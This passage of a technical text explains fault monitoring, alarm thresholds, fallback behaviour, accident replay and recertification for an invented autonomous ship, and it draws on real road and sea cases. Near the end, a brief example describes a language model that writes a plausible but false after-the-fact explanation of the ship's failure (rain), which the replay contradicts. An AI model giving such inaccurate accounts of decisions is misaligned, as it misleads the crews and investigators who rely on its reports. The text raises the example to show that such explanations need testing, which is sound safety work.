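A count above 3.27 is more likely at a rate of five than at a rate of two, and a lower count is more likely at a rate of two. With a threshold of 8, the test runs as follows:

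| Day | Lost tracks | Running total S |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | 0 |
| 5 | 5 | 1.73 |
| 6 | 4 | 2.46 |
| 7 | 6 | 5.19 |
| 8 | 5 | 6.92 |
| 9 | 7 | 10.65: alarm |

The alarm comes on day nine, the fifth day of raised counts. A simple limit of seven lost tracks in one day would also have raised an alarm on day nine, but on a healthy ship it would raise a false alarm about every 220 days. The cumulative sum would raise a false alarm less than once in 1,500 days on average.

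That figure assumes only chance affects the counts. A week of rough weather could also raise them, so engineers should compare each day's count with what is normal for that wave height. The test is also too slow to catch a sudden failure. A rise to three lost tracks a day, just below the reference value, could easily go unnoticed for a couple of months.

If the radar becomes too weak for the software to start tracks for small boats, the software has fewer tracks to lose, so the count of lost tracks may fall. Engineers should therefore run a second sum that detects decreases, and count new tracks as well as lost ones.

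### Inputs unlike the training data

A monitor can also measure how much an input differs from a neural network's training data, even if nobody has listed the condition that makes the input unusual.

The Mahalanobis distance measures how far an input x is from the average of the training data, μ:

D = √[(x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)]

The covariance matrix Σ describes how much each measurement varies and which ones vary together. On the invented ship, for example, radar echoes from the waves usually get stronger as the wind rises. Suppose their correlation is 0.8. If both are 1.5 standard deviations above average, D is 1.6, which is ordinary. If the echoes are 1.5 standard deviations above average and the wind is 1.5 below, D is 4.7. Neither value is unusual by itself, but in normally distributed data a combination this unusual would occur about once in 77,000 measurements, so the radar may have the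 wrong settings.

Reconstruction error suits more complicated patterns. An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses its input into fewer numbers and then tries to rebuild it. Engineers train it on normal data only, so it usually rebuilds unfamiliar inputs badly. For an input with m values, the error is

E = (1/m) Σ (xⱼ − x̂ⱼ)²

where x̂ⱼ is the rebuilt value. The monitor raises an alarm if E exceeds its average on normal data by some number of standard deviations.

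The choice of that number matters a great deal. Rossi, Mariani and Riganelli (2025), in *From PREVENTion to REACTion*, tested an autoencoder on simulated data from a ship's compressed-air system, supplied by the Italian shipbuilder Fincantieri. They counted the false alarms before the fault began in each of eight scenarios:

| Threshold, in standard deviations | False alarms per scenario | Scenarios with no false alarms | False-alarm rate if errors were normally distributed |
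|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 135 to 633 | 0 of 8 | 1 in 15 |
| 3 | 97 to 338 | 0 of 8 | 1 in 740 |
| 4.5 | 5 to 59 | 0 of 8 | 1 in 290,000 |
| 6 | 0 to 27 | 4 of 8 | 1 in a billion |
| 9 | 0 to 10 | 5 of 8 | Practically zero |

Half of the scenarios had at least ten false alarms at a threshold of six standard deviations, which would almost never produce one if the errors were normally distributed. Engineers therefore have to measure the false-alarm rate on healthy data instead of calculating it from a textbook formula. Rossi and colleagues recommend a threshold between 7.5 and 9 for this system. They found that thresholds set too high missed some failures altogether, but they report no overall detection rate.

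A conformal score avoids the assumption about the shape of the distribution. Engineers set aside n normal inputs that they did not use for training and calculate an anomaly score for each, such as its reconstruction error. For a new input with score s, the monitor calculates

p = (1 + number of the n scores that are at least s)/(n + 1)

With 999 normal inputs, p can be as low as 0.001. If the monitor raises an alarm only at that value, at most one normal input in 1,000 will cause a false alarm on average. This guarantee holds only if the new inputs come from the same conditions as the 999. If all 999 came from summer trials, a winter voyage may produce many more alarms. The method also doesn't guarantee that the monitor will detect any faults.

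In *Digital Twin-based Out-of-Distribution Detection in Autonomous Vessels*, Isaku, Sartaj and Ali (2025) use one network to predict the next 60 seconds of a vessel's motion from the last 60, and an autoencoder's reconstruction error to check whether the predicted motion is normal. They tested the method on five simulated vessels disturbed by sensor noise, shifted rudder angles and sudden currents. With the threshold set to classify 95 percent of one class correctly, the method classified up to 99 percent of the other correctly. Even the best result implies that it wrongly flagged about 1 percent of normal states or more, so a ship running the check every second would have about 36 or more false alarms an hour.

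### Confident errors on familiar inputs

None of these monitors reliably detects when a network gives a wrong answer with high confidence about an ordinary-looking image. Suppose the invented ship has the camera network that learned to recognise boats by their wakes instead of their hulls, and an angler is drifting ahead in a wooden boat. The drifting boat leaves no wake, so the network reports open water with 99 percent confidence. The boat also gives only a faint radar echo, which the tracking software discards as a wave.

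The weather and the traffic count are within their limits. Without a track, the monitor has no predicted position to compare with a measurement and no lost track to add to the daily count. The image is close to thousands of training images of empty sea, so its Mahalanobis distance and reconstruction error are low. The network's confidence does not reliably reveal the mistake, because it comes from the same fitted values that produced it.

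A monitor needs different information to catch this error. It could compare the camera images with the raw radar echoes, before the tracking software discards the faint ones, or run several separately trained copies of the network and raise an alarm when their outputs differ. Both methods would cause more false alarms, since many faint echoes really are waves.

Another option is to use a model with much broader training. *Foundation models on the bridge* (Christensen, Tufte and colleagues, 2025) uses a vision-language model, which can interpret images and answer in words. Such a model may recognise that a diver-down flag means there are people in the water, which software that detects only obstacles and distances would miss. But running the model on every frame takes too much time and computing power, so a faster anomaly monitor selects which frames to send to it. If the monitor classifies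 the drifting boat as ordinary sea, the vision-language model never receives the image.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a monitor on the invented ship runs once a minute, and each check has a 0.1 percent chance of a false alarm. The ship has one real fault every 2,000 hours. In that time, the monitor makes 120,000 checks and raises about 120 false alarms, or one every 17 hours. Even if it detects every real fault, fewer than one alarm in 100 is real.

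That is for one monitor. If each of the system's 30 inputs had its own monitor, the officer would get a false alarm about every 33 minutes, or more than 40 a day, and might come to accept the alarms as normal, as the crew of the supply vessel Jack Edwards did.

The same problem appears in published results. *Early Fault Detection on CMAPSS with Unsupervised LSTM Autoencoders* (2026) tested a detector on NASA's data set of aircraft engine failures. It detected at least 72.5 percent of abnormal periods and passed more than 96 percent of normal ones. But only about 1 percent of the periods were abnormal, so 20 to 37 percent of its alarms were real. The paper defends this trade-off because an unnecessary inspection costs much less than a missed engine failure. That argument works for maintenance on the ground, but it is weaker on a ship, where an officer has to look away from the traffic to deal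 with each alarm.

A persistence rule requires several alarms in a row. If false alarms were independent, two would occur in consecutive minutes only about once in three years of service. But rain or glare can last for several minutes. Suppose half of the false alarms continue into a second minute, half of those into a third, and so on. Suppose also that a fault appears when the motorboat from the earlier example is 10.8 minutes from its closest approach. The ship must begin its turn six minutes before that, which leaves 4.8 minutes:

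| Alarms required in a row | False alarms per real fault | Added delay | Time left for the officer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | None | 4.8 minutes |
| 3 | 30 | 2 minutes | 2.8 minutes |
| 5 | 7.5 | 4 minutes | 0.8 minutes |

Requiring five alarms would remove most of the false ones but leave the officer less than a minute to respond. It would also miss a loose connection that fails for two minutes at a time. A rule of three alarms in any ten minutes works better for that kind of fault.

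Independent evidence can reduce false alarms with less delay. Suppose the ship alerts the officer only if a second monitor, based on a different sensor, raises an alarm in the same minute. If the two monitors' false alarms were independent, there would be 0.12 false alerts per real fault. If 5 percent of false alarms had a shared cause, such as heavy rain, there would be about six per real fault. Requiring both alarms also means missing more faults, because if each monitor independently detects 90 percent of faults, only 81 percent are detected by both.

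The second source may also not be available immediately. To check the radar's range against AIS, the monitor needs another vessel nearby with a working transponder. The invented ship has an encounter every 72 minutes on average, so the monitor might wait more than an hour. That delay is acceptable if the radar is weakening slowly, but a check that late is useless in an encounter already under way. As a compromise, the ship could slow slightly or allow more room after one alarm, and call the officer only after confirmation.

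Engineers need long records of healthy operation to measure false-alarm rates, and records of real faults to measure detection rates. Both are scarce at sea, which Bahoo Toroody, Bondarenko and colleagues (2026), in *Marine Engine Fault Dataset*, attribute to the rarity of failures, the division of data among many companies, and worries about confidentiality and liability. They therefore deliberately damaged or restricted a real three-cylinder marine diesel and published the measurements. Among other things, they taped over its air filter, welded injector holes shut and blew air into its cooling pump.

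Researchers can now compare detectors on data from the same real engine, although a filter blocked with tape may not behave exactly like one that clogs over months. The data are less useful for measuring false alarms, because Bahoo Toroody and colleagues ran the healthy engine for only about an hour before each of 17 fault tests. By the zero-failure calculation, a detector with no false alarms in those 17 hours could still have one every six hours in service.

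### From alert to takeover

IMO sets no maximum number of alerts, but it wants as few as possible, especially high-priority ones, and no more than one for each situation where practicable. It also wants alerts for lost redundancy, equipment failures and critical systems near the edge of their design domains. If the invented ship's camera counts as a critical system, it will cause an alert every evening as the light fades. The designers could reasonably treat dusk as a planned change of mode and reserve the alert for unexpected camera failures, such as one at noon.

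A single fault can also set off many monitors. If a power supply fails, the officer needs one alert about the power supply, not separate ones about the radar, the camera and the AIS receiver. The software that Rossi and colleagues tested analyses which abnormal measurements help predict others, then shows the operator the three components most likely to have caused the problem. A language model then finds repair instructions in the ship's manuals. A Fincantieri expert judged the instructions relevant, but noted that those for engine failures did not mention the compressor, whose performance had declined first.

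The response depends on how much the ship has lost. On the invented ship, it might go like this:

1. **One radar fails.** The officer gets an alert about the lost backup. The ship is now in a degraded state and continues with the other radar, the camera and AIS.
2. **The second radar fails.** The ship enters a fallback state. IMO wants it to notify both the crew and any remote operators of this change.
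3. **The officer takes over.** The override has to be simple, work immediately and be independent of the navigation system, so that it still works if the software has frozen.
4. **The fallback state fails too.** If the engine then stops, for example, the crew follows a contingency plan, such as anchoring or calling a tug.

A ship that depends on an operator ashore may also need to enter a fallback state when it loses its data link, because the operator can't take over without it.

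Even when an override works immediately, the officer needs time to get ready to take over. IMO asks for "ample time" to understand the situation but gives no figure. Christensen and colleagues cite an experiment with highly automated inland vessels, which suggests that takeovers need more than 20 seconds even in simple situations, and a survey on merchant ships, which suggests several minutes. If the officer on the invented ship needs three minutes, a rule that requires three alarms in a row is already slightly too slow for the motorboat. Remote supervision adds to the problem, as operators in another study Christensen and colleagues cite performed worse with three vessels than with one.

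### Why stopping is not always safe

The standard response to a serious fault in a car is to stop. Road-vehicle standards define a minimal risk condition as a "stable, stopped condition", according to *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026). But a ship that stops its engine keeps moving for some distance and then drifts. A two-knot current would carry the invented ship a nautical mile in half an hour, possibly onto a shoal or into a wind farm.

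Slowing down gives the officer more time, but it also makes the ship harder to turn away from danger. At four knots, the invented ship's rudder has about a ninth of the force it has at 12 knots, ignoring the wash from the propeller.

Other vessels may not expect the invented ship to stop, so a ferry that plans to pass behind it could find it stationary across its path. Under the collision regulations, a drifting ship still counts as under way, so stopping the engine does not cancel its duty to give way. Anchoring would hold the ship in place, and IMO wants anchors that work automatically or by remote control in a fallback state. But anchoring requires suitable depth and a seabed without cables, and an anchored ship can still block a narrow channel.

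The ship therefore needs different fallback states for different places. In open water it might slow down and keep its heading, while in a channel it might follow the marked route at the lowest speed that still gives good steering. IMO says more than one independent fallback state should be available at any time if the risk assessment requires it. Independence matters because a fallback that follows a marked route is no use if satellite positioning has failed.

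Christensen and colleagues tested a more flexible fallback on a small research ferry in a sheltered harbour. After an alert, software marks up to 15 short paths over open water on the camera image. The vision-language model selects one or keeps the ferry in position. The ferry follows the selected path at one knot until the operator takes over with a joystick. The whole sequence worked in the harbour, and in simulated fires the system moved the vessel farther from the danger than simpler rules did.

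If the model fails to respond, or no safe path is available, the ferry holds its position. This default suits a small vessel with thrusters that can push in any direction. A loaded 90-metre cargo ship with one propeller and a rudder can't hold its position in a crosswind, so its designers would need to choose another default and test it in wind and current.

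## Finding the cause of a failure from the logs

One evening in late October, the invented ship is heading north at 12 knots in rain. Visibility is 2.2 nautical miles, and the fading light is still just within the forward camera's design domain. A nine-metre wooden fishing boat without a transponder is crossing from the right at 5 knots. The ship must give way, but it holds its course. A minute before the two would collide, the boat's skipper puts the engine astern, and the ship passes about 150 metres ahead. The officer on watch notices nothing, and the skipper complains two days later.

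The investigators have the ship's logs and the skipper's phone, which recorded the boat's track. They take these steps:

1. Preserve the data and the exact software.
2. Align the clocks.
3. Build a timeline.
4. Find the first departure from correct behaviour.
5. List the rival causes and what each one predicts.
6. Replay the recorded inputs.
7. Change one factor at a time, then combine the changes.
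8. Search older logs and the rest of the fleet for the same pattern.
9. Compare the failure with the test record to learn why the tests missed it.

### Preserving the evidence

The owner first stops the ship from overwriting its 30 days of sensor data and copies the drives. The copies have to include the program files, the neural network's weights and the settings in use on the evening of the failure. Restarting a computer or installing an update before the copies are made could erase data held in memory.

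Physical evidence can disappear before anyone looks for it. By the time the skipper complained, a deckhand had wiped the camera lenses, so nobody could check them for dirt. But the ship's bow rail is always in the forward camera's view, and in the recorded video the rail's contrast fell by half after a gale three days before the failure. The contrast recovered at 08:10 on the morning after the failure, the cleaning time recorded on the deckhand's worksheet. A film of dried salt on the lens would explain both changes.

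Investigators must also separate damage that led to a failure from damage that resulted from it. After the supply vessel Jack Edwards collided with a cargo ship, its crew found the starboard steering gear not working and covered in black oil. According to The Maritime Executive, the NTSB thought the collision was unlikely to have caused this because the gear was well aft of the point of impact. Technicians later found bad seals and suspected that a damaged dust ring had let debris build up.

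### From the clocks to the first wrong step

The ship's radar and camera computers both logged two brief power dips, one at noon and one at six in the evening. By the camera computer's clock, the first dip came 1.2 seconds later than by the radar computer's, and the second came 3.0 seconds later. The camera clock was therefore gaining 0.3 seconds an hour. At 17:20 it was 2.8 seconds ahead, and the investigators subtract that from the camera's times. They can now put the events in order:

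| Time | Event | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 19 days earlier | An update makes the radar's clutter filter, which removes echoes from waves, stricter | Software version log |
| 3 days earlier | Salt begins to blur the forward camera | Video of the bow rail |
| 17:19:00 | Both radars receive echoes from the boat at 2.6 nautical miles, and the filter removes nearly all of them | Raw radar data |
| 17:23:40 | The camera network reports a possible boat with a confidence of 0.41, but the tracking software ignores anything below 0.60 | Decision log |
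| 17:25:00 | The deadline for a turn passes, six minutes before the closest approach | Boat's track |
| 17:30:00 | The skipper puts the engine astern | Phone |
| 17:31:00 | The ship passes about 150 metres ahead of the boat | Phone and ship's position |

The software made its first mistake in this encounter at 17:19, when the filter began removing the echoes of a real boat. The danger became visible 11 minutes later, at 17:30. An investigator who looked only at the missed turn would have examined the route planner and found nothing wrong with it, because the boat was missing from the planner's data.

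### Rival causes

The timeline suggests an explanation, but other causes could have produced the same steady course. The investigators write down what each one would leave in the logs before they look for it:

| Possible cause | What the logs should contain | What they contain |
|---|---|---|
| The wooden boat reflected too little radar | No raw echoes at the boat's position | Echoes on many sweeps |
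| The clutter filter removed the echoes | Echoes before the filter but not after it | This pattern |
| Rain or dusk hid the boat from the camera | Low contrast in all six cameras | Low contrast in one |
| The network never learned to recognise wooden boats | Low confidence even through a clean lens | A confidence of 0.83 when the investigators film the boat again |
| The planner rejected a turn | A track of the boat and a list of rejected turns | No track |
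| Somebody switched the system off | A change of mode | None |

A human override is worth checking for, even if a witness is sure that the AI was in control. In June 2026 a Tesla left a street in Katy, Texas, and killed a woman in her home. The driver told police that the self-driving software was on. *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash* (Condon, 2026) reports that the NTSB concluded the driver had overridden the software by pressing the accelerator hard.

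### Replaying the encounter

In a replay, engineers run the same program with the same settings as on the night and feed it the recorded inputs. If its commands differ from those it gave at sea, the log is incomplete and further experiments would be unreliable.

The invented ship's software repeats its mistake, so the investigators can try changes. This is a counterfactual test: it asks what the software would have done if one thing had been different. They run both versions of the filter with both states of the lens:

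| | Old clutter filter | Updated clutter filter |
|---|---|---|
| **Clean lens** | Turn ordered 10 minutes before closest approach | Turn ordered 7.2 minutes before |
| **Salt on the lens** | Turn ordered 10 minutes before | No turn |

The ship misses the six-minute deadline only when it has the updated filter and its camera isn't clean. With the old filter, the radar finds the boat while it is still too far away for the camera to see. With the updated filter, the ship depends on the camera, and a clean camera finds the boat just in time.

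An engineer who started from the failure and changed one factor could easily stop too early. Either restoring the old filter or cleaning the lens prevents the failure, so whichever the engineer tried first would look like the sole cause. Starting from a ship with neither fault is just as misleading, because adding one fault alone doesn't cause the failure. The original testers had worked this way and passed each change. With five suspected factors, trying every combination takes 32 replays, which a computer can still finish in an afternoon. Sitorus and colleagues use a modular simulator that suits this job, because engineers can replace one component's model without changing the rest.

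Dekker (2017), in *The Field Guide*, describes accidents as the result of several factors, "each necessary and only jointly sufficient". This description fits the table well, but only for that evening's light. After dark, the ship can't rely on the camera. When the investigators rerun the replay without it, the updated filter alone causes the failure, which makes the filter the more dangerous of the two faults.

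Some cells of the table are more reliable than others. The investigators had the raw echoes and both program files, so they could swap the filter exactly. They could not remove the salt from the recorded images, so for the top row they used the new film of the boat, shot at the same distances on a similar evening. The results in that row therefore depend on how similar the two evenings were.

A single replay may also succeed or fail by luck. Suppose the old filter lets the boat's echo through on 40 percent of sweeps and the updated one on 5 percent, and the software needs three sweeps in a row to start a track. Each radar makes 144 sweeps between 17:19 and 17:25. If the sweeps are independent, the old filter almost always produces a track in that time, while the updated one produces a track only 1.7 percent of the time, or about 3 percent with two radars. The investigators should therefore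 repeat each run many times with small random changes to the echoes.

### The fleet and the test record

Suppose the owner has twenty identical ships that all received the update on the same day. The investigators run the old filter on every ship's raw radar data from the 21 days since then and list the boats that the old filter detects but the updated one missed. There are 160, all small and without transponders. The cameras detected 156 of them. The ships passed the other four at less than half a nautical mile without turning. These were the fishing boat, two boats after dark, and one in front of another salty lens. Nobody had complained about the last three.

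The fleet would have had about 5,800 encounters in that time. Excluding the failure that prompted the search, there were three failures, or about five per 10,000 encounters, which is five times the claimed limit. With so few failures, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from one to 15 per 10,000. The decision logs also show that the ships started fewer tracks from the day of the update. A monitor that checks only for rising track losses would miss this drop.

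The test record shows why testing did not catch the problem with the update. The ship's 10,000 simulated encounters all used the old filter, so they did not test the updated software. The radar supplier tested the updated filter with clean cameras, and the camera team had tested dirty lenses with the old filter. Even a test that combined the updated filter with dirty lenses would have missed the failure unless it also included a small boat with a weak echo and no transponder.

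In the testers' runs with small boats and clean cameras, the update delayed the turn from 10 minutes to about seven minutes before the closest approach. This was a warning, but every run still met the deadline, and the testers had compared only the number of passes.

### The Uber reconstruction

The best-known published reconstruction of this kind concerns a car. In March 2018 an Uber test vehicle, a modified Volvo SUV, killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, at night. Uber gave the NTSB a playback of the sensor data, and investigators used it to work out how the software had classified her:

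| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not on the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown object | Switches between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
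| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The sensors detected the pedestrian in good time, and the software reported no sensor or system failure. But whenever the software changed its classification of her, it discarded her earlier positions, so it usually treated her as stationary. When a classification lasted long enough to calculate her movement, the software assumed that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would follow the lane. It never classified her as a pedestrian, because the design did not allow for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

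When the software recognised the emergency, it delayed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because it was worried about sudden braking for false alarms. The software could also brake at no more than 7 metres per second squared, and could increase braking by no more than 5 metres per second cubed. Within those limits, a car at 44 mph needs about 41 metres to stop, a distance it covers in 2.1 seconds at that speed. With 1.2 seconds left, the car could not have stopped in time even without the delay, so the decisive errors were those in the earlier rows of the table.

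The operator was also supposed to prevent the crash. She looked down from about six seconds before impact until about one second before, and took the wheel with 0.02 seconds left. The software had planned a gradual slowdown 0.2 seconds before impact, but because of a small communication delay, the NTSB could not tell whether the slowdown began before she took over.

Uber later simulated the crash with software from September 2018 and reported that this version would have recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact and braked in time. This is useful evidence that the new version handles the situation better, but it can't show which change would have prevented the crash, because Uber had made several at once. The software now kept an object's history after reclassifying it, accounted for pedestrians crossing anywhere, and no longer paused before braking.

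### A newer case with thinner logs

The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) covers two crashes from early 2024, in which Ford cars in hands-free mode hit stationary vehicles at 74.7 mph in San Antonio and 72.4 mph in Philadelphia. The logs record no braking or steering by the drivers or the cars before impact.

Investigators had less data than in the Uber case. One of the San Antonio car's data streams ended about five and a half minutes before the crash. By design, neither car recorded the speed limit it had detected or whether the version of cruise control that follows speed limits was on. The NTSB now wants regulators to require a record of when such systems are available, what alerts they give and what faults they detect.

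Two features of Ford's design might have kept the cars from braking. Above 65 mph, the cruise control ignores vehicles it has never detected moving, because it could mistake a sign or a bridge for a stopped vehicle. The separate emergency braking system needs high confidence from combined radar and camera data, which Ford told investigators it wouldn't expect for a stationary vehicle in such conditions.

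The invented ship's software acts if either sensor finds a boat, so it fails only if both are impaired. A system that requires both sensors to find the boat may fail when just one is impaired, so its two-by-two table could have three failures instead of one.

### What a replay leaves uncertain

A replay is exact only until the software gives a different command from the one recorded. Once the simulated ship turns, the recorded radar data no longer match its position, so a simulator has to generate the rest, using an assumption about what the fishing boat's skipper would have done. A right turn takes the ship behind the fishing boat if the boat keeps going, but a skipper alarmed by a 90-metre ship might stop, and the ship would then be turning towards a stationary boat. The replay table therefore gives the time of each turn but not how far apart the vessels would have passed. Uber's simulation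 had the same limitation because it used the pedestrian's known positions.

Timing faults may not reappear in the laboratory. At sea, a busy computer may process two messages in the wrong order, while the same program on an idle laboratory computer handles them correctly. Engineers can improve their chances of reproducing the fault by using the same model of computer under the same load and delivering each message at its logged arrival time. Even then, if the fault appears in one run out of 200, they need about 600 runs for a 95 percent chance of seeing it.

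Explanations that a model produces need testing too. Suppose a language model summarises the ship's logs for the crew and gives the plausible explanation that heavy rain hid the boat. The language model took no part in the decision and wrote its account afterwards. The replay contradicts that account, because with the old filter the ship finds the boat in the same rain. A heat map of the pixels that most influenced a neural network is more directly related to the decision, but it can also mislead. Engineers should alter the highlighted part of the image and check whether the network's output changes.

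Hindsight is harder to test for. In one hour, the camera network reported 90 objects with confidences between 0.40 and 0.60. One of them, at 0.41, was a boat, and the other 89 were waves. The investigators know which one was the boat, so it seems obvious that the software should have reacted to it, but a threshold of 0.40 would have made the ship react to a wave about every 40 seconds. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Analyzing Accidents and Incidents with CAST* recommends asking why an action made sense to people at the time, because listing what they should have done explains nothing. For software, the equivalent is checking how often the same inputs turned out to be harmless.

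### Root causes and systems methods

In root-cause analysis, investigators work backwards from the failure, asking "why?" until they reach something that can be fixed. The ship failed to turn because it had no track, it had no track because the filter removed the echoes, and the filter removed them because of the update. This method is quick and leads to a repair. But another investigator could investigate the camera instead and blame the cleaning schedule. MIT OpenCourseWare calls the belief in one root cause a seduction, because it gives an illusion of control while the process that produced the fault continues.

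CAST (Causal Analysis based on System Theory) treats an accident as a failure of control. For each person, organisation or program that was supposed to keep the system safe, the analyst lists its responsibilities, its unsafe actions, the context of those actions, and the flaws in its model of the situation.

Paul Nelson, a pilot at the airline Comair, applied the method to a 2006 accident in Lexington, Kentucky, in which a Comair crew took off from the wrong runway, which was too short. Nothing on the aircraft had failed. The crew believed they were on the right runway, and their chart did not show a taxi route that had changed during construction. The airport had faxed the airline a notice, but it never reached the crew. One tired controller was doing two jobs, and the airport had passed its last three inspections. Disciplining the pilots would have left these conditions in place for the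 next crew.

Applied to the invented ship, CAST gives:

| Who or what | Unsafe action | Flaw in its picture of the situation | Context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation software | Ordered no turn | No boat in its list of tracks | Stricter filter, salty lens |
| Officer on watch | Did not take over | Took an empty screen to mean an empty sea | Rain, no alarm, months without a failure |
| Radar supplier | Released a filter that removes weak echoes | Expected the camera to find small boats | Complaints about turns for waves |
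| Shipowner | Left the lens dirty for three days | Expected the radar to find what the camera missed | Cleaning schedule written for summer |
| Ship's manufacturer | Approved the update without a joint test | Saw it as a change to the radar only | Separate radar and camera teams |

The supplier relied on the camera and the owner relied on the radar, and neither knew that the other had weakened the backup. The replay could not have shown this, because the logs don't record what anyone expected.

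In January 2026, a Waymo robotaxi in Austin stopped for a school bus and sent a remote assistant a query about whether the bus's signals were active. The assistant wrongly answered no, and the car drove past, according to Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026). A root-cause analysis might end with the assistant's mistake, but an investigator using CAST would also ask what the assistant could see and why one wrong answer was enough to send the car past the bus.

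The cause of a violation affects how to judge a repair such as Waymo's school-bus update, which NHTSA is still investigating. A violation that follows a person's wrong answer needs a different repair from one in which the software misreads the bus, but a count of violations doesn't distinguish between them.

CAST takes longer than the replay, relies on interviews as well as logs, and can produce a long list of flaws without ranking them. A shipowner with twenty ships at sea needs to know today that the filter is dangerous after dark, and the replay is the quicker way to find out. CAST is better at explaining why five parties let the fault through.

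System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is its counterpart for use before an accident. Leveson's *STPA Handbook* bases it on a model of accidents that includes causes other than component failures. Analysts list each command the system can give and ask when it would be dangerous to omit it, give it, give it too early or too late, or stop it too soon. They then look for ways each dangerous case could arise, including ones where every part meets its specification.

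For the invented ship, one entry would be "no turn ordered when a boat is crossing from the right". The analysts would then ask how the list of tracks could be missing that boat, and one possible answer is that the radar and the camera are both weak at the same time. They might not have thought of salt, but they could still have required every change to one sensor's software to be tested with the other sensor impaired.

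## Deciding whether the ship may sail again

The replays blamed the updated clutter filter and a salty camera lens, and after dark the filter alone. All twenty ships in the invented fleet have that filter, so the owner must decide what they may do tonight, and later what would justify returning the system to full control. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* treats the release of a car as a binary decision, go or no-go. The shipowner has more choices:

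| Option | On the invented ship | Evidence needed | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair and return | Restore the old filter or write a better one | Replays, fresh tests of similar conditions, regression tests | Flag state, after a survey |
| Narrow the envelope | Use the system only in daylight with clean lenses | The fault can't cause a failure within the new limits, and the ship detects when it reaches them | Flag state, because the concept of operations changes |
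| Supervise more closely | Add a lookout who doesn't rely on the system's screen | Trials in which officers take over in time | Owner and flag state, which approves the minimum crew |
| Withdraw the function | Officers navigate | Enough qualified crew, and controls that work without the system | Owner or master, at once |

Withdrawing the function is the quickest option. The owner can do it tonight and choose among the other options later. The IMO already expects a ship to be able to operate safely by other means if its navigation system fails.

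Closer supervision alone would not have worked in October. The ship had to turn six minutes before the closest approach, and an officer needs perhaps three minutes to take over, so the officer would have had to notice the boat about nine minutes ahead. The two vessels were closing at 13 knots, which would have put the boat nearly two nautical miles away. It was raining at dusk, visibility was 2.2 miles, and the boat was nine metres long. In such conditions the ship would also have to slow down, or the officer would have to be navigating already.

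Narrowing the envelope leaves the software unchanged, so more of the old evidence stays relevant. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) calculates how much evidence carries over when a self-driving car moves from winter to summer traffic. In its example, the assessor is 90 percent confident that summer is no more dangerous than winter, and 80 percent confident that the car fails in fewer than one in 10,000 scenarios in each season. A thousand failure-free winter scenarios then replace only about 120 summer ones, and further winter scenarios add less and less. The calculation assumes no failures in either season, so the invented ship's record deserves less credit.

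The new limits also have to cover the conditions that trigger the fault. A daylight rule would have prevented two of the fleet's four known failures, and a lens check would have prevented the other two. But the owner would have chosen both limits to fit those four cases, so they may not prevent other failures. For example, low sun might blind a clean camera in daylight.

Restoring the old filter is the easiest repair. The ship sailed about 1,500 hours with that filter and had no failures, and in the replay the filter detected the fishing boat even through salt. But the ship would again turn needlessly for waves, which is why the supplier changed the filter.

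### Surveys and certificates

Under section 5.2 of the MASS Code, a ship should have an additional survey after any major repair or modification of its autonomous systems. IMO's examples include repairs after a serious failure, and software updates that may affect the compatibility, security or stability of any software system. A survey should also follow repairs that result from an investigation under regulation I/11 of SOLAS, the main treaty on ship safety. The repair to the filter clearly requires a survey. It is arguable whether the update that caused the trouble needed one, because IMO does not define "major" and the manufacturer regarded the update as only a change to the radar.

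The rule on risk assessment leaves a similar gap. Under section 6.4.2, the applicant should repeat the relevant part of the assessment if a change to the ship alters its concept of operations. Under another section, the concept of operations should be reviewed after any software change. A manufacturer could review it, conclude that it needs no changes and not repeat any of the risk assessment. The flag state can make this harder by requiring the concept of operations to state which sensor the ship relies on to find small boats. The filter update would then have required a change to the document, because it shifted that job from the radar to the camera.

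Even a careful survey can reach the wrong answer, which is a good reason to limit the first approval. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini's *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* cites the Boeing 737 MAX as a case where the assessment before service was badly wrong, and calls for risk assessments to explicitly include the possibility that they are wrong.

The provisional certificate in IMO's section 5.5 would suit this case. The flag state can issue one before full-scale tests, once the individual systems have passed their own tests and it has accepted any simulation results. The flag state sets how long and where the certificate applies, and the ship must still undergo surveys. IMO also calls for extra safeguards during the tests, such as a different mode of operation from the final one. For the repaired ship, the certificate might cover 60 days on one stretch of coast, with an officer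 keeping a full lookout.

IMO wrote this section for ships going through their first approval and does not explicitly apply it to ships returning to service after a failure. A flag state could reasonably treat a repaired ship as if it were back in the testing step. Since the Code is not yet mandatory, the flag state can also set its own conditions.

### What the old hours are worth

The invented ship has completed 1,800 hours, 1,000 in trials and 800 in service, with one failure. One failure raises the 3 in the zero-failure bound to 4.74, so the 95 percent upper bound is 4.74/1,800, or about 0.0026 failures an hour. This bound is too optimistic for the updated filter, which the ship used for only about 310 of those hours. For that version alone, the bound is 4.74/310, or 0.015 failures an hour.

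Once the developers repair the filter, the ship has new software again. Hours run on the old software count towards the new software's record only as far as someone can show that the new software behaves as the old did.

An assessor can refuse all credit and restart the count at zero. This is simple and avoids arguments about how similar the versions are.

Regression testing, in which engineers rerun earlier tests on the changed software to find anything that has stopped working, can justify some credit. The 10,000 simulated encounters take less than two hours on 100 computers. The engineers should compare margins as well as passes, which the filter update's testers failed to do. Hake and colleagues record the conditions, dependencies and pass criterion for each requirement, so that developers can see which tests an update affects. For the clutter filter, the dependencies should include the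 camera.

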